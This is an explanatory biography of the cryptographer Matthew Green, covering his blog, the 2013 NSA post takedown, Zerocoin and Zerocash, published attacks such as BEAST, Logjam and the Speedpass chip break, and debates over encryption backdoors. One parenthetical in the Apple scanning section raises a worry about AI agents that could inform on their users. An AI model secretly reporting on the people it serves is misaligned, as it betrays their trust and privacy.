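# Matthew Green: cryptographer, blogger and commentator on encryption and AI services

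## Who is Matthew Green, and how did he become a public voice on cryptography?

Matthew Green (born 1976) is an American cryptographer who teaches computer science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret, and prove who sent it, when strangers can intercept it. Green works on applied cryptography. He helped design Zerocoin and Zerocash, the basis of the cryptocurrency Zcash, and has found flaws in security products that millions of people used.

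Outside the field he is better known as an explainer. He has written the blog *A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering* since September 2011. When news breaks that someone has cracked or weakened a common form of encryption, he tends to publish a plain-language account of what probably happened and say which parts are guesses. Metacast's *World-leaders in Cryptography* (2024) put his following on X at 140,000, and CoinDesk's *Matthew Green*, a 2025 conference biography, lists the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters among the outlets that cite him. His specialty has also become a political subject because governments have kept asking for ways into encrypted phones and messages.

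### Encryption, keys and backdoors

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long secret number, can read it. In his first month of posts, from an introduction up to *Bram Cohen Corrected* (2011), Green explains why sharing a key used to be manageable and no longer is. A general and his officers could agree on a key in advance and try to keep it from the enemy. Today messages cross networks in full view of eavesdroppers, and people want to communicate securely with websites they have never visited. Public-key encryption lets them do so without agreeing on a key in advance. Each party has a pair of linked keys, publishes the one that locks messages and keeps the one that opens them secret.

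Each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the number of possible keys. One of the flaws Green helped find was in an anti-theft chip for car keys. The chip used a 40-bit cryptographic key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and specialized hardware could try them all in a few hours. The same search is hopeless against a 128-bit key.

It matters just as much who holds the keys. An ordinary webmail service encrypts a message on its way to the company's servers, where the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people communicating can decrypt the messages, so the company carrying them cannot read them. Some end-to-end systems protect messages better than others. In *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, Green passes on another researcher's complaint that X encrypts every message with the recipient's single long-term public key. Anyone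 who steals the matching secret key can then read years of old messages. The Signal protocol limits this damage by continually replacing its keys.

A backdoor is a deliberate way for a government or company to read data that encryption would otherwise protect. It might be a spare copy of every key, or a random number generator that produces keys an insider can predict. Officials who want a backdoor usually call it "exceptional access". Green has long opposed backdoors.

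### From audio coding to private databases

Green earned degrees in computer science and electronic music at Oberlin College in Ohio. In 1999 he joined AT&T Laboratories in Florham Park, New Jersey, where he worked on audio coding, secure content distribution, streaming video and methods for locating wireless devices. Content distribution is hard to secure because the seller has to give the customer both a locked file and the means of opening it. Green later described the adversary in such systems as someone who probably has the hardware in his living room and can attack it 100,000 times if he needs to.

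CryptoSlate's *Matthew Green* gives conflicting dates for when he left AT&T, with 2003 in its biography and June 2004 in its job list. It also dates the start of his doctoral studies at Johns Hopkins to 2003, so he may have spent a year working at AT&T while studying, though this is a guess.

In 2005, while a graduate student, Green founded the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators with two fellow students and the Hopkins professor Avi Rubin. Green was its chief technology officer until 2011. The firm evaluated and designed security systems, and he wrote in his first month of blogging that fixing other people's cryptographic mistakes had earned him a good living.

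Green's doctoral adviser was Susan Hohenberger. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Susan Hohenberger* dates his doctorate to 2008 and lists Ronald Rivest, the R in the RSA encryption system, as her adviser. The project's *Matthew Green* lists two of his students, Christina Garman and Ian Miers, with doctorates from 2017. Both worked with him on Zerocoin.

The thesis, *Cryptography For Secure And Private Databases*, begins with America Online's 2006 leak of search histories from more than 600,000 customers. The company's research division had removed the names before releasing the data, but the searches alone revealed a good deal about who the customers were. Green wanted to protect database queries, while most earlier research had tried to protect the records. If a disease specialist looks up a patient, the query itself suggests a diagnosis, and an insurer might act on it.

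He began with oblivious transfer, a type of protocol that lets a user retrieve a fixed number of records from a database and nothing more, without the operator learning which ones. Two of his constructions use identity-based encryption, in which any label can serve as a public key and the holder of a master secret can compute the matching decryption key. In outline, the operator encrypts each record under its number and gives the user the whole encrypted collection. A user who wants record 57 requests the key for "57" in a disguised form, so that the operator computes it without seeing the number. The user then removes the disguise to get the key, which decrypts only that record.

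The thesis also deals with operators who might cheat, for example by corrupting a single record and waiting to see who complains, which would reveal who had asked for it. A third protocol stays secure when many users run it at once alongside other protocols. Green then added access rules that depend on a user's earlier requests, even though the operator does not know what those requests were.

### Posts, companies and outside interests

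CryptoSlate lists Green as an assistant research professor at Johns Hopkins from November 2009 to August 2015. Sources differ on his present rank. CryptoSlate and Coin Center's *Matthew Green* list him as an associate professor, while CoinDesk's 2025 page and RSA Conference's *Matthew Green* list him as an assistant professor. PreVeil, a company that sells encrypted email, gives both ranks in one entry. Green calls himself a "professor", which in American usage covers every rank. He was most likely an associate professor at the time of those profiles, since the "assistant" entries look like outdated biographies, but his own wording would also fit a later promotion.

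Green has business interests in the technologies he writes about. He co-founded the security companies Zeutro and Sealance. Sealance checks that blockchain transactions comply with regulations by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. CoinDesk described him in 2025 as a scientist at Forte Labs, a blockchain company. CryptoSlate lists him as chief scientist of Cryptography Engineering LLC, and PreVeil features him on its company page. He has also sat on the board of the Open Crypto Audit Project, which arranged a public audit of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt.

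So Green has probably stood to gain from wider use of zero-knowledge proofs and encryption generally, and he recommends both in his writing. None of these profiles lists what he owns or earns, but his blog posts lay out his reasoning in steps that another cryptographer can check.

### A course about failure

Green began the blog as a compressed version of a semester-long course he taught from time to time. Its introduction said it would be mostly about what goes wrong when people try to put modern cryptography into real products. In an index of his early posts, Green lists the first few as dating from when he thought the blog was a book. The early posts range from satellite phones to the cryptography of *Star Trek*. By December 2011, he regretted how much he had missed that year (Green 2011, *2011 Redux*).

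Green's style was evident from his first month of blogging. In September 2011 the press reported BEAST, an attack on the encryption that protects web connections, before its discoverers had published the details. Green worked out how the attack might work and warned readers that everything he wrote might be wrong.

The attack he reconstructed exploits a shortcut in the older version of the web protocol, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Before encrypting a block, the protocol combines it with the previous block of ciphertext using XOR (⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. A captured block C therefore equals Enc(key, M ⊕ C′), where M is the secret and C′ is the ciphertext block before it. Each new message should begin with a fresh random value, the IV, but the designers reused the last ciphertext block of the previous message, so an eavesdropper knows the IV in advance.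 If she can also run a script in the victim's browser, she can test a guess for M by having the script send IV ⊕ M ⊕ C′. The browser mixes in the IV, the two IVs cancel, and the output is C again if the guess is right.

Guessing 16 unknown bytes would take about 2^127 attempts on average. But if an attacker can shift the data so that she already knows 15 of them, she has at most 256 possibilities to try for the last one. She can then shift the data again and guess the next byte. On October 2 Green added a note that the attack worked pretty much as he had described.

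He could be rude as well. *Bram Cohen Corrected* criticized cryptographic advice from Cohen, who invented the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, because Green thought bad advice was worse coming from someone with authority. It also stated what Green called his first law, that number theory will almost never break your RSA encryption but your own faulty implementation very well might. In a footnote, Green admitted that he had first printed the wrong value for the standard RSA exponent himself. Cohen replied in the comments, and Green later called him a good sport.

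Green's method is much the same fifteen years later. *Anonymous credentials* (Green, 2026) begins with laws in 25 US states and at least a dozen countries that require websites to check ages. Routine identity checks could produce a record of everything a person does online. Green explains an alternative that goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum in the 1980s, and he introduces it with the example of a nightclub. The doorman sees your ID and gives you a plain wristband, and the bartender sees only the wristband.

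He then asks why everyone shouldn't get an identical digital wristband. Software can be copied perfectly, so one stolen credential could admit many bots. Chaum's remedy was a blind signature. The user picks a random serial number, the issuer signs it without seeing it, and the website accepts each number only once. This resembles the disguised request in Green's thesis. However, a frequent visitor would need thousands of credentials a day, which makes the scheme less practical.

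Zero-knowledge proofs allow a user to use one credential up to N times. The credential contains her secret key K, and she computes the serial number for her i-th visit as SN = PRF(K, i), where PRF is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without K. She also proves, without revealing K or i, that she computed SN correctly from the K in her credential and that 0 ≤ i < N. If she tries to visit more than N times, she has to reuse some i, and the site rejects the repeated serial number.

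Green is less keen on Google's plan to tie credentials to secure chips in phones. Some cheap Android phones have poor chips, and an anonymous system is only as strong as the worst of them, because nobody can tell cloned credentials apart. The April sequel, also *Anonymous credentials* (2026), covers working systems such as Privacy Pass, where a user can bind a credential to one newspaper's site on one day without the issuer seeing which site.

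The blog's subjects have shifted lately. The sidebar beside an old post, *Cryptography is a systems problem* (2013), shows 1,095 subscribers and a list of most-read posts, several of which are about AI.

### September 2013: the NSA post

In the summer of 2013, a reporter from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica called Green with background questions about encryption. The reporter seemed convinced that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, could defeat much of it, and the two discussed how it might. Green mainly worried about sounding like a crank. On September 5, ProPublica, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported on the agency's program against encryption, code-named Bullrun, using documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had taken. The ProPublica and *Times* story quoted Green.

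Green (2013) responded the same day in *On the NSA*, writing that he hadn't been "even close to cranky enough". The reports described a $250 million-a-year effort that included weakening technical standards and working with manufacturers to weaken products. Green described three ways an agency can break encryption. It can attack the mathematics, which rarely works against standard algorithms. It can attack the software and hardware, which for mass surveillance means getting weaknesses built in beforehand. It can also get the keys from the people who hold them. He thought the leaks pointed to the second and third.

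He then listed the software he suspected. He put Microsoft's encryption code first because outsiders could not build it for themselves and because Microsoft's software ran nearly 40 percent of the web servers that used encryption. The open-source library OpenSSL came second. He also thought it possible, even probable, that the agency was stealing keys from American companies without their executives' knowledge.

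Green called all this "sheer speculation", and it is weak evidence of what the NSA had actually done. He had seen only the published documents, and he corrected the post after readers caught an error and an omission. The post was useful as a guide to where to look. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later added a link to it in *NSA*, his own post on the same leaks, and called it excellent.

On Monday, September 9, Andrew Douglas, interim dean of the engineering school, emailed Green. According to Talking Points Memo's *Johns Hopkins Backs Off Request About Professor's NSA Blog Post*, Green announced on Twitter that a university official had asked him to remove all copies of the post from university servers. He complied, but the original stayed up on Google's blogging service. The university said it made the request because the post linked to classified material and displayed the NSA's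 logo.

Neither objection lasted long, since newspapers had already published the classified material and Green took the logo down. ProPublica's *Johns Hopkins and the Case of the Missing NSA Blog Post* recounts that within hours of his tweets, the university said he could restore the Hopkins copy of his post. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2013), the student paper, found that administrators had not consulted the university's lawyers in any depth before approaching him. Higher Ed Dive reported the view that Hopkins, as a private institution, had the legal right to order the removal.

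The complaint had started at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, which employed about 5,000 people and did many projects for the NSA. Dennis O'Shea, a Hopkins spokesman, said that someone there found the post by chance and alerted a colleague on the main campus. He said the laboratory meant the message only as information, that someone may have misread it as a request, and that the federal government had no part in it. The university's account is plausible, and the coverage has revealed no evidence of government pressure, but the account also shows that the dean needed little prompting to act.

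Douglas apologized to Green in writing on Tuesday. He said he had "acted too quickly", on inadequate and partly wrong information, without giving Green a chance to correct it. He wrote that he had wanted to protect Green and the university from legal consequences, and he recognized the value of Green's comments to the public debate.

Some people on campus were not reassured. The political scientist Renee Marlin-Bennett told the News-Letter that she was less worried about the dean's mistake than that people might patrol faculty blogs and report what they disliked. Joseph Haley, a graduate student, drafted a petition on academic freedom and objected to the university's dependence on defense money. The historian Stuart Leslie thought the takedown had been pointless because the post was already news around the world.

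Green was still an assistant research professor when his dispute with the dean brought him national coverage through the Associated Press' *Hopkins apologizes to professor for blog removal*. The security podcast Risky Business ran his side of the story the following week, in Gray and Boileau's *Matthew Green tells his story*. He also gave a talk to a general audience at TEDxMidAtlantic about the NSA's attacks on encryption. It is hard to say how much of his later audience he owes to the dispute, since ProPublica had sought him out before it began.

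## What has Green built and broken as a researcher?

Green's best-known designs began with a privacy weakness in Bitcoin. Bitcoin records every payment in a public ledger, the blockchain, which computers around the world copy and check, so no bank has to approve a payment, but anyone can read the whole history. Users appear under pseudonyms, which offer little privacy once someone works out which payments are linked. Researchers had already traced the spending of 25,000 bitcoins allegedly stolen in 2011.

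People who wanted privacy could pay a "laundry" to mix their coins with other people's, but the operator could keep records or steal the money. *Zerocoin* (2013), by Miers, Garman, Green and Avi Rubin, proposed a way to mix coins without an operator.

### One Zerocoin payment

Suppose Alice wants to break the link between a bitcoin and her past. She picks two secret random numbers, S and r, and computes

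c = g^S · h^r mod p

S is the coin's serial number, and r is a number that hides it. The large prime p and the numbers g and h are public, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The result, c, is a commitment, like a sealed envelope with S inside. Alice posts c on the ledger along with her bitcoin, which goes into escrow.

Later Alice publishes S, with a zero-knowledge proof that she knows an r that opens one of the posted envelopes to S. The proof does not reveal r or which envelope is hers. The network checks the proof and checks that the serial number S has not been used before. If both checks pass, Alice can collect a bitcoin from escrow. If she tries to spend the coin twice, she has to publish the same S, and the network rejects it.

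The commitment has to hide S and also stop Alice from changing it. It hides S perfectly, because for any other serial number S′ there is some r′ that gives the same c. To change S, Alice would need to find such a pair, with g^S · h^r = g^S′ · h^r′. She could then rearrange this equation to work out which power of g equals h. That is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve on ordinary computers when the numbers are well chosen and large enough.

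Zerocoin builds its proofs on a technique by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. In a simpler case than Zerocoin's, Alice wants to prove she knows x, where y = g^x is public. She picks a random k and sends t = g^k. The checker replies with a random number e, and she answers with z = k + ex. The checker confirms that g^z = t · y^e. Alice can't answer reliably without x, yet z reveals nothing about x because k masks x. On a ledger there is nobody to send e, so she computes it by hashing t and the rest of the transaction.

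Proving "my coin is one of these" by comparing it with each coin in turn would make the proof grow with every coin posted. Zerocoin instead combines them all into a single number, A = u^(c₁·c₂·…·cₙ) mod N. With coins 3, 5 and 7, A is u^105. The owner of coin 5 holds a "witness", u^21, and raising it to the fifth power gives A. She proves in zero knowledge that she has a coin and a witness that fit. (Real coins are very large primes.)

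A user's privacy still depends on other people having unspent coins. If people have spent every earlier coin and Alice then posts a new one, everyone knows the next coin spent is hers.

### From Zerocoin to Zerocash

Zerocoin's proofs exceeded Bitcoin's 10-kilobyte limit on transactions, though Miers and colleagues found that their modified software could check a block of 800 Zerocoin transactions in under five minutes, within Bitcoin's ten-minute cycle. Coins came in fixed values, so users couldn't make change, and amounts stayed visible. Zerocoin let people hide where their bitcoins came from without trusting a service that could steal them, but they couldn't pay each other directly in zerocoins and would still have shopped with bitcoins.

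*Zerocash* (2014), by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, removed these limits with a newer kind of zero-knowledge proof, the zk-SNARK. It can cover any calculation that can be written as a circuit, and it stays short however long the calculation is. The paper reported that a Zerocoin proof took more than 45 kilobytes and 450 milliseconds to check, while a Zerocash proof took 288 bytes and 5.4 milliseconds on a desktop computer. *Rational Zero*, a follow-up to Zerocoin by Garman, Green and colleagues, gave the size of a Zerocoin proof as 25 kilobytes. The two figures probably differ because the size depends heavily on the security settings, but a Zerocash proof is far smaller than either. The burden moved to the sender, who needed about two minutes on one processor thread and an 896-megabyte file of public parameters to make a payment.

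In Zerocash a commitment contains the coin's value and its owner's address as well as the secret behind its serial number. To pay Bob, Alice "pours" old coins into new ones and proves, without showing any of the hidden amounts, that

new value 1 + new value 2 + public value = old value 1 + old value 2

The public value covers any amount Alice converts back to ordinary bitcoins, and can be zero. One new coin might go to Bob and the other back to Alice as change. She encrypts the details Bob needs so that only he can read them, and puts them on the ledger. The serial number of Bob's coin depends on a secret key that Alice doesn't have, so she can't take the coin back or see when he spends it.

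Green was one of four authors on the Zerocoin paper and one of seven on the Zerocash paper, and neither paper specifies who contributed what. But Eli Ben-Sasson had presented the idea of using zk-SNARKs with Bitcoin at a 2013 conference, and the proof software came from him, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza. Green, Miers and Garman brought their experience from Zerocoin. Green can fairly be called a co-designer of Zerocash, but its proof system was mostly other people's work.

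### The trusted setup and the counterfeiting flaws

Zerocash needed someone to generate its public parameters once, at the start, from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs and create money from nothing, and this might go unnoticed because the system hides amounts. Ben-Sasson and colleagues acknowledged the risk, noted that a corrupt setup would not expose anyone's payments, and suggested splitting the setup among several parties.

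Before Zcash, the currency built on the design, launched in October 2016, six participants each generated a share of the secret and were supposed to destroy it. One honest participant was enough to keep the secret safe. In 2022 it emerged that Edward Snowden had taken part under a false name. Critics objected that outsiders could not verify that the shares had been destroyed. This seems a fair objection to a currency meant to do without trusted parties, though recovering the secret would have required all six to collude or be compromised.

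The first serious flaw did not require any of them to cheat. On March 1, 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, spotted a mathematical mistake while tidying up a conference talk, Hackett (2019) reported in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. The mistake was in an earlier paper on the proof system that Green had not co-written. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the key generation process produced extra values that should never have been public. A cheat could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

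SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that only four people knew about the flaw until an upgrade called Sapling fixed it on October 28, 2018. The company told the public the following February. The secrecy made sense because an attacker who learned of the flaw could have created counterfeit money without being detected.

It happened again in 2026, in Orchard, the largest of the "shielded pools" where Zcash keeps private funds. Orchard had opened in May 2022 with a proof system that needs no trusted setup. On May 29, 2026, the researcher Taylor Hornby, working with an AI model, found that Orchard did not enforce one of its checks. An attacker could have used the flaw to create unlimited coins, and Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) acknowledged in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that no cryptographic proof could show whether anyone had.

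Developers suspended Orchard on June 2 and corrected it the next day. Zcash's price fell by more than half after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). On July 28 a new pool, Ironwood, replaced Orchard, which now allows only withdrawals. Ironwood uses the corrected circuit, which its developers have formally verified, meaning they have a mathematical proof that it follows its specification. The main result of zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* was an earlier attempt to formally verify Orchard, but the auditors still warned readers not to take an absence of findings as a guarantee.

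In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, Schneier (2026) took the episode as evidence that blockchains are too fragile to be a good idea. A reader replied that the uncertainty was specific to Zcash, since most blockchains let anyone count the coins. The reader has a point about counterfeiting that nobody can see, which is possible in Zcash because it hides amounts.

Zcash has a partial answer, an accounting rule called the turnstile, which prevents more money from leaving a pool than people verifiably put into it. If Orchard took in 100 coins and a counterfeiter added 10, the first 100 coins could leave and the last 10 would be stuck. This protects the total supply, but a counterfeiter who leaves early gets real money and an honest user who leaves late takes the loss. Galaxy Research, part of a firm that trades cryptocurrencies, was therefore too generous when it described any counterfeits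 as "permanently quarantined".

Galaxy also expects that if Orchard empties without triggering the rule, the flaw was never used. But some owners have surely lost their keys, and their coins, which will never leave Orchard, could hide a small forgery. As of July 30, about 410,000 coins had reached Ironwood and 3.29 million remained in Orchard.

### Car keys and Speedpass

Green had been breaking other people's systems since graduate school. In 2005 Stephen Bono, Green, Adam Stubblefield and colleagues published *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, about a Texas Instruments radio chip. The chip was in millions of car keys and in Speedpass, a key-ring tag that drivers waved at Exxon and Mobil pumps to pay for gasoline. A reader sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip scrambles with its secret key before sending back 24 bits. A car won't start unless that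 response is correct.

Texas Instruments had kept the scrambling method secret. The team started from a rough published diagram, sent chosen challenges to an ordinary chip, and worked out the missing details from its responses. They then needed only the 40-bit key. One 24-bit response narrows the 2^40 possible keys to about 2^16 (65,536), and a second almost always leaves just one. Sixteen programmable chips working in parallel found a key in under an hour.

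They then built a device that imitated the original tag, bought gasoline with it, and started a car. The attack defeated only the car's electronic protection, so they still needed a metal key that fit the ignition. A thief would also have had to get a radio reader close to the victim's key. The lesson for designers was to use a longer key and a published cipher that outsiders had already tried to break.

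### Dual EC and Logjam

After the Snowden leaks, suspicion fell on Dual EC, a random number generator in a US government standard. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies P by its secret state to get the next state, then multiplies Q by that new state to get its output. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can multiply an output by d to get the generator's next state and predict everything it produces from then on, including encryption keys. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but they can recover those by trying about 65,000 possibilities.

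Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out this possibility in 2007. It was less clear whether it would work against real web connections, because each exposes only a little random output. Stephen Checkoway, Green and eight others tested it in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They couldn't know the secret d behind the official points, if anyone had kept it, so they substituted their own points and attacked four encryption libraries.

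The team broke the C version of BSAFE, a library from the security company RSA, in seconds. Attacking Microsoft's library took much more computing. OpenSSL's certified version had a bug that stopped Dual EC from running, so the team had to fix the bug before attacking the library. Green had listed Microsoft and OpenSSL first among his suspects in his 2013 NSA post, so his list was misleading about this weakness.

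The experiment showed what someone with the secret could do, but not whether the NSA had it. The US standards agency dropped Dual EC in 2014. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls. A team that included Green found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another value, and whoever chose that value could decrypt customers' traffic.

Logjam, also from 2015, exploited weakened encryption that US export rules had forced companies to ship abroad in the 1990s and that many servers still supported. David Adrian, Green and twelve others described the attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. The attack targets Diffie–Hellman, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. One sends g^a mod p, the other sends g^b mod p, and both can compute g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper would have to solve a discrete logarithm to get a or b.

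An attacker sitting between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that the server used a 512-bit export-grade prime. The browser would accept the prime because the server's signature didn't cover which grade of encryption the two had chosen. Breaking a connection that used a 512-bit prime took a lot of computing, but most of it depended only on the prime, and 82% of vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computing on that prime, the team could break each connection that used it in about a minute. This exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

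The team then extrapolated to 1024-bit primes, which were still in ordinary use. They estimated that a state could afford the computation, and that breaking a single prime would allow eavesdropping on two-thirds of the virtual private networks of a common type. They argued that leaked documents about NSA decryption were consistent with such a break. This is weaker evidence than the 512-bit attack, which they carried out, because the documents are also consistent with stolen keys.

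### Checking TrueCrypt

In October 2013 Green and the security engineer Kenneth White started raising money to audit TrueCrypt. The program's developers were anonymous and many people relied on it, so the Snowden leaks raised fears that it contained a backdoor. Green and White organized the audit and hired professional firms to do most of the work.

The first review, in April 2014, covered the Windows driver and startup code and found eleven problems but no backdoor. A month later TrueCrypt's developers abruptly abandoned the program and warned users that it might be insecure. The audit continued, and in April 2015 the second review, of the cryptography, found four problems. The worst was that on Windows the program could fail to collect some of its randomness and continue without reporting the failure. Green judged the software relatively well designed, with no sign of a deliberate backdoor.

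That September, James Forshaw of Google found two more flaws in the Windows driver, one serious enough to let an attacker take over a running computer. The first review had covered the same driver but missed both flaws. The flaws did not break the disk encryption and looked like ordinary mistakes, but users who had taken the audit as proof that the software was safe had read too much into it.

### Tracking tags

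Green's later research has returned to design. In *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (2024), Gabrielle Beck, Harry Eldridge, Green and colleagues studied Bluetooth tracking tags. People attach tags such as Apple's AirTag to their keys, but stalkers also hide them in other people's bags. Frequently changing a tag's identifier protects its owner from being followed, but it also makes a stalker's tag hard for the victim's phone to recognize. Apple compromised by having a tag keep the same identifier for a day when it is away from its owner, which lets strangers follow an honest owner's lost property for that long.

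Their alternative hides the tag's identity in a polynomial, a curve determined by a fixed number of points. Each broadcast carries a new-looking identifier and one point on the curve. A passerby collects too few points to learn anything, but if the tag follows someone for, say, an hour, their phone collects enough to reconstruct the curve and raise an alarm. In a crowd, the phone receives points from many tags mixed together and sorts them using methods from error-correcting codes.

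## What has Green argued about government access to encrypted data?

Green opposes backdoors mostly on practical grounds, because he doubts that anyone can build one that only the right people will use. He and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts made that case in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, July 2015). The paper responded to officials who wanted companies to guarantee police access to encrypted data. Many of the group had studied the same question in 1997, the last time governments pressed for such access.

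### Keys Under Doormats

The simplest backdoor is key escrow, which MIT's *Recitation 25*, a class handout on the report, explains in a few lines. An app encrypts a message M with a fresh key k, then locks k with Bob's public key so that only Bob can recover it. Under escrow the app locks k a second time, with a public key whose secret half the authorities hold:

Enc(k, M), Enc(Bob, k), Enc(police, k)

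Officers with a warrant intercept all this, recover k and read M. The mathematics is easy, but one secret key now opens everybody's messages, and someone has to guard it for years while using it regularly.

Abelson and colleagues pointed out that escrow would force developers to give up continually replacing keys to protect old messages, a practice Signal follows. It would also make software more complicated. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to deploy and test the access features, which could interact with other features in unforeseen ways, and testing is harder when a feature is meant to work in secret. The stored keys would also attract attackers, since a thief who got them would have the same access as the police. An example came five months later, when it emerged that an intruder had altered the Dual EC generator in Juniper's firewalls.

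If Britain can require access, so can China, and a company that sells phones in both countries has no obvious reason to obey only one. Bruce Schneier, one of the fifteen authors, made this point again about Apple in *UK Demanded Apple Add a Backdoor to iCloud* (2025). He expected China to demand help in exposing dissidents, and thought Apple depended too much on Chinese sales and factories to refuse.

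The police case for access starts with warrants. A judge can let officers search a house or tap a phone line, and many people think the contents of a phone should be no different. Encryption can put the best evidence of a murder or of child abuse beyond the reach of any court. An access scheme can also be worth having even if it doesn't catch everyone. The Daily Signal reported that Robert Litt, then general counsel to the US director of national intelligence, conceded that special access could weaken many people's security and that criminals could switch to other products, but said some criminals would be "sloppy and stupid". He was surely right, since most people keep the settings their phone came with.

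Opponents of backdoors reply that careless criminals leave other evidence, while a backdoor exposes everyone who uses the product. *Talking in the Dark*, a paper on how to conduct the debate, describes it as a dispute between two ideas of security, one resting on capable police and the other on sound encryption. Neither side has a good count of the crimes that access would solve or the break-ins it would cause. Abelson and colleagues listed problems that any proposal would have to solve, but they did not prove that safe access is impossible.

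In 2021, Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer published designs for government access systems in which misuse would be hard to hide. They found that providing access to messages sent after a warrant took effect was easier than providing access to earlier ones, which required a kind of cryptography that nobody knows how to make practical.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Checking on the user's own device is called client-side scanning. The phone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo, designed to survive resizing and small edits, and compare it with a list of fingerprints drawn from child-protection organizations. The result would be hidden from both the phone and its owner. Apple could open the flagged photos only once an account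 had about 30 matches, and an employee would then review them before the company reported anyone. The threshold used the same idea as the tracking tags Green later worked on. Each match would give Apple one point on a curve, and Apple would need about 30 points to reconstruct the key to the photos.

Green broke the news on Twitter the day before and called the plan a really bad idea. He then set out his objections in the *New York Times* with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. iCloud photos were not end-to-end encrypted at the time, so Apple could have scanned them on its own servers. Green asked why anyone would build a scanner into the phone unless they meant to use it on encrypted files one day. Once it existed, a government could demand that Apple search for something else, such as political material. Users would not know, because they could not inspect the list. (He has since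 raised a similar worry about AI agents that could inform on their users.)

He also warned that an innocent picture might share a fingerprint with an illegal one. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting software from an iPhone and made two different pictures that shared a fingerprint. Apple answered that the extracted software was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It promised to refuse any government request to search for other material, and to use only images that organizations in at least two countries had listed. Child-protection groups welcomed the plan, and Apple could fairly say that it would learn less about innocent customers than companies that scan everything on their servers do.

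Apple's cryptography was careful, and I don't think the matching pictures made it unworkable. Its promise to refuse government demands was much weaker, since Apple obeys the law in the countries where it sells phones. The company postponed the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. The following year it defended the decision with an argument close to Green's, that scanning for one kind of content can lead to demands to scan for others. Abuse victims sued Apple in 2024 for abandoning the scheme, but the company has given no sign of reviving it.

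### The British order

Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection in the same week that it dropped scanning. This optional setting extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups and photos. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into that data. The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February and reported that it covered users worldwide. The government issued the order under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which forbids companies to disclose such orders.

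Green wrote about the order on his Cryptography Engineering blog, where he acknowledged that encryption strong enough to stop thieves and hostile states can also stop the police. He was most alarmed that British ministers could weaken the security of Americans without telling them. He and Stamos proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that Congress ban American companies from building backdoors for foreign governments. Apple would then have had to break either British or American law, and could not have complied quietly.

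The danger had precedents. Schneier recalled that in 2004 hackers took over the eavesdropping system of a Greek mobile network and spied on the prime minister, and that China had recently got into the equivalent systems at American phone companies. ACT, a technology trade group, says in *The UK's Revised Encryption Backdoor Demand Still Threatens U.S. Privacy and Security* (2025) that the Chinese hackers probably came in through access that a US wiretapping law requires. These cases concerned phone networks rather than backups, but both involved access built for police.

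British officials would not confirm that the order existed. They defended the powers as necessary against terrorists and child abusers, and pointed to the safeguards. A minister and a judge must both approve an order, and officers need separate authorization to read a particular person's data. These safeguards limit the British state but do nothing to stop a foreign hacker.

Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain in February 2025 and appealed the order. City Journal said Apple faced "an uphill battle" because the Act grants such wide powers. But Apple had support from President Trump, who said the order was like something you hear about with China. That August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to back down. By October the press was reporting a new order, limited to British users.

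In January, Landau, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) were still arguing against the British effort, in *The U.K.’s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks*. All three had worked on *Keys Under Doormats* with Green. Fox News reported continuing American objections in *UK spy powers draw US scrutiny over alleged Apple encryption backdoor demand*. The fate of the revised order is still not public, but Britain has already gained from Apple's withdrawal of the setting, which left new British users with backups that Apple can read and can therefore hand over.

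### Green v. Department of Justice

Outsiders can check a company's security claims only if they are allowed to take its products apart. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software inside ordinary devices. Green wanted to publish security flaws in commercial products and feared that manufacturers would use the law against him.

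Green sued the US government in July 2016 with the hardware designer Andrew Huang and Huang's company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini represented them for free. The plaintiffs argued that the ban violated the First Amendment because it blocked lawful research and speech along with piracy. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years, but the plaintiffs said this made matters worse because people had to ask an official for permission before they could speak.

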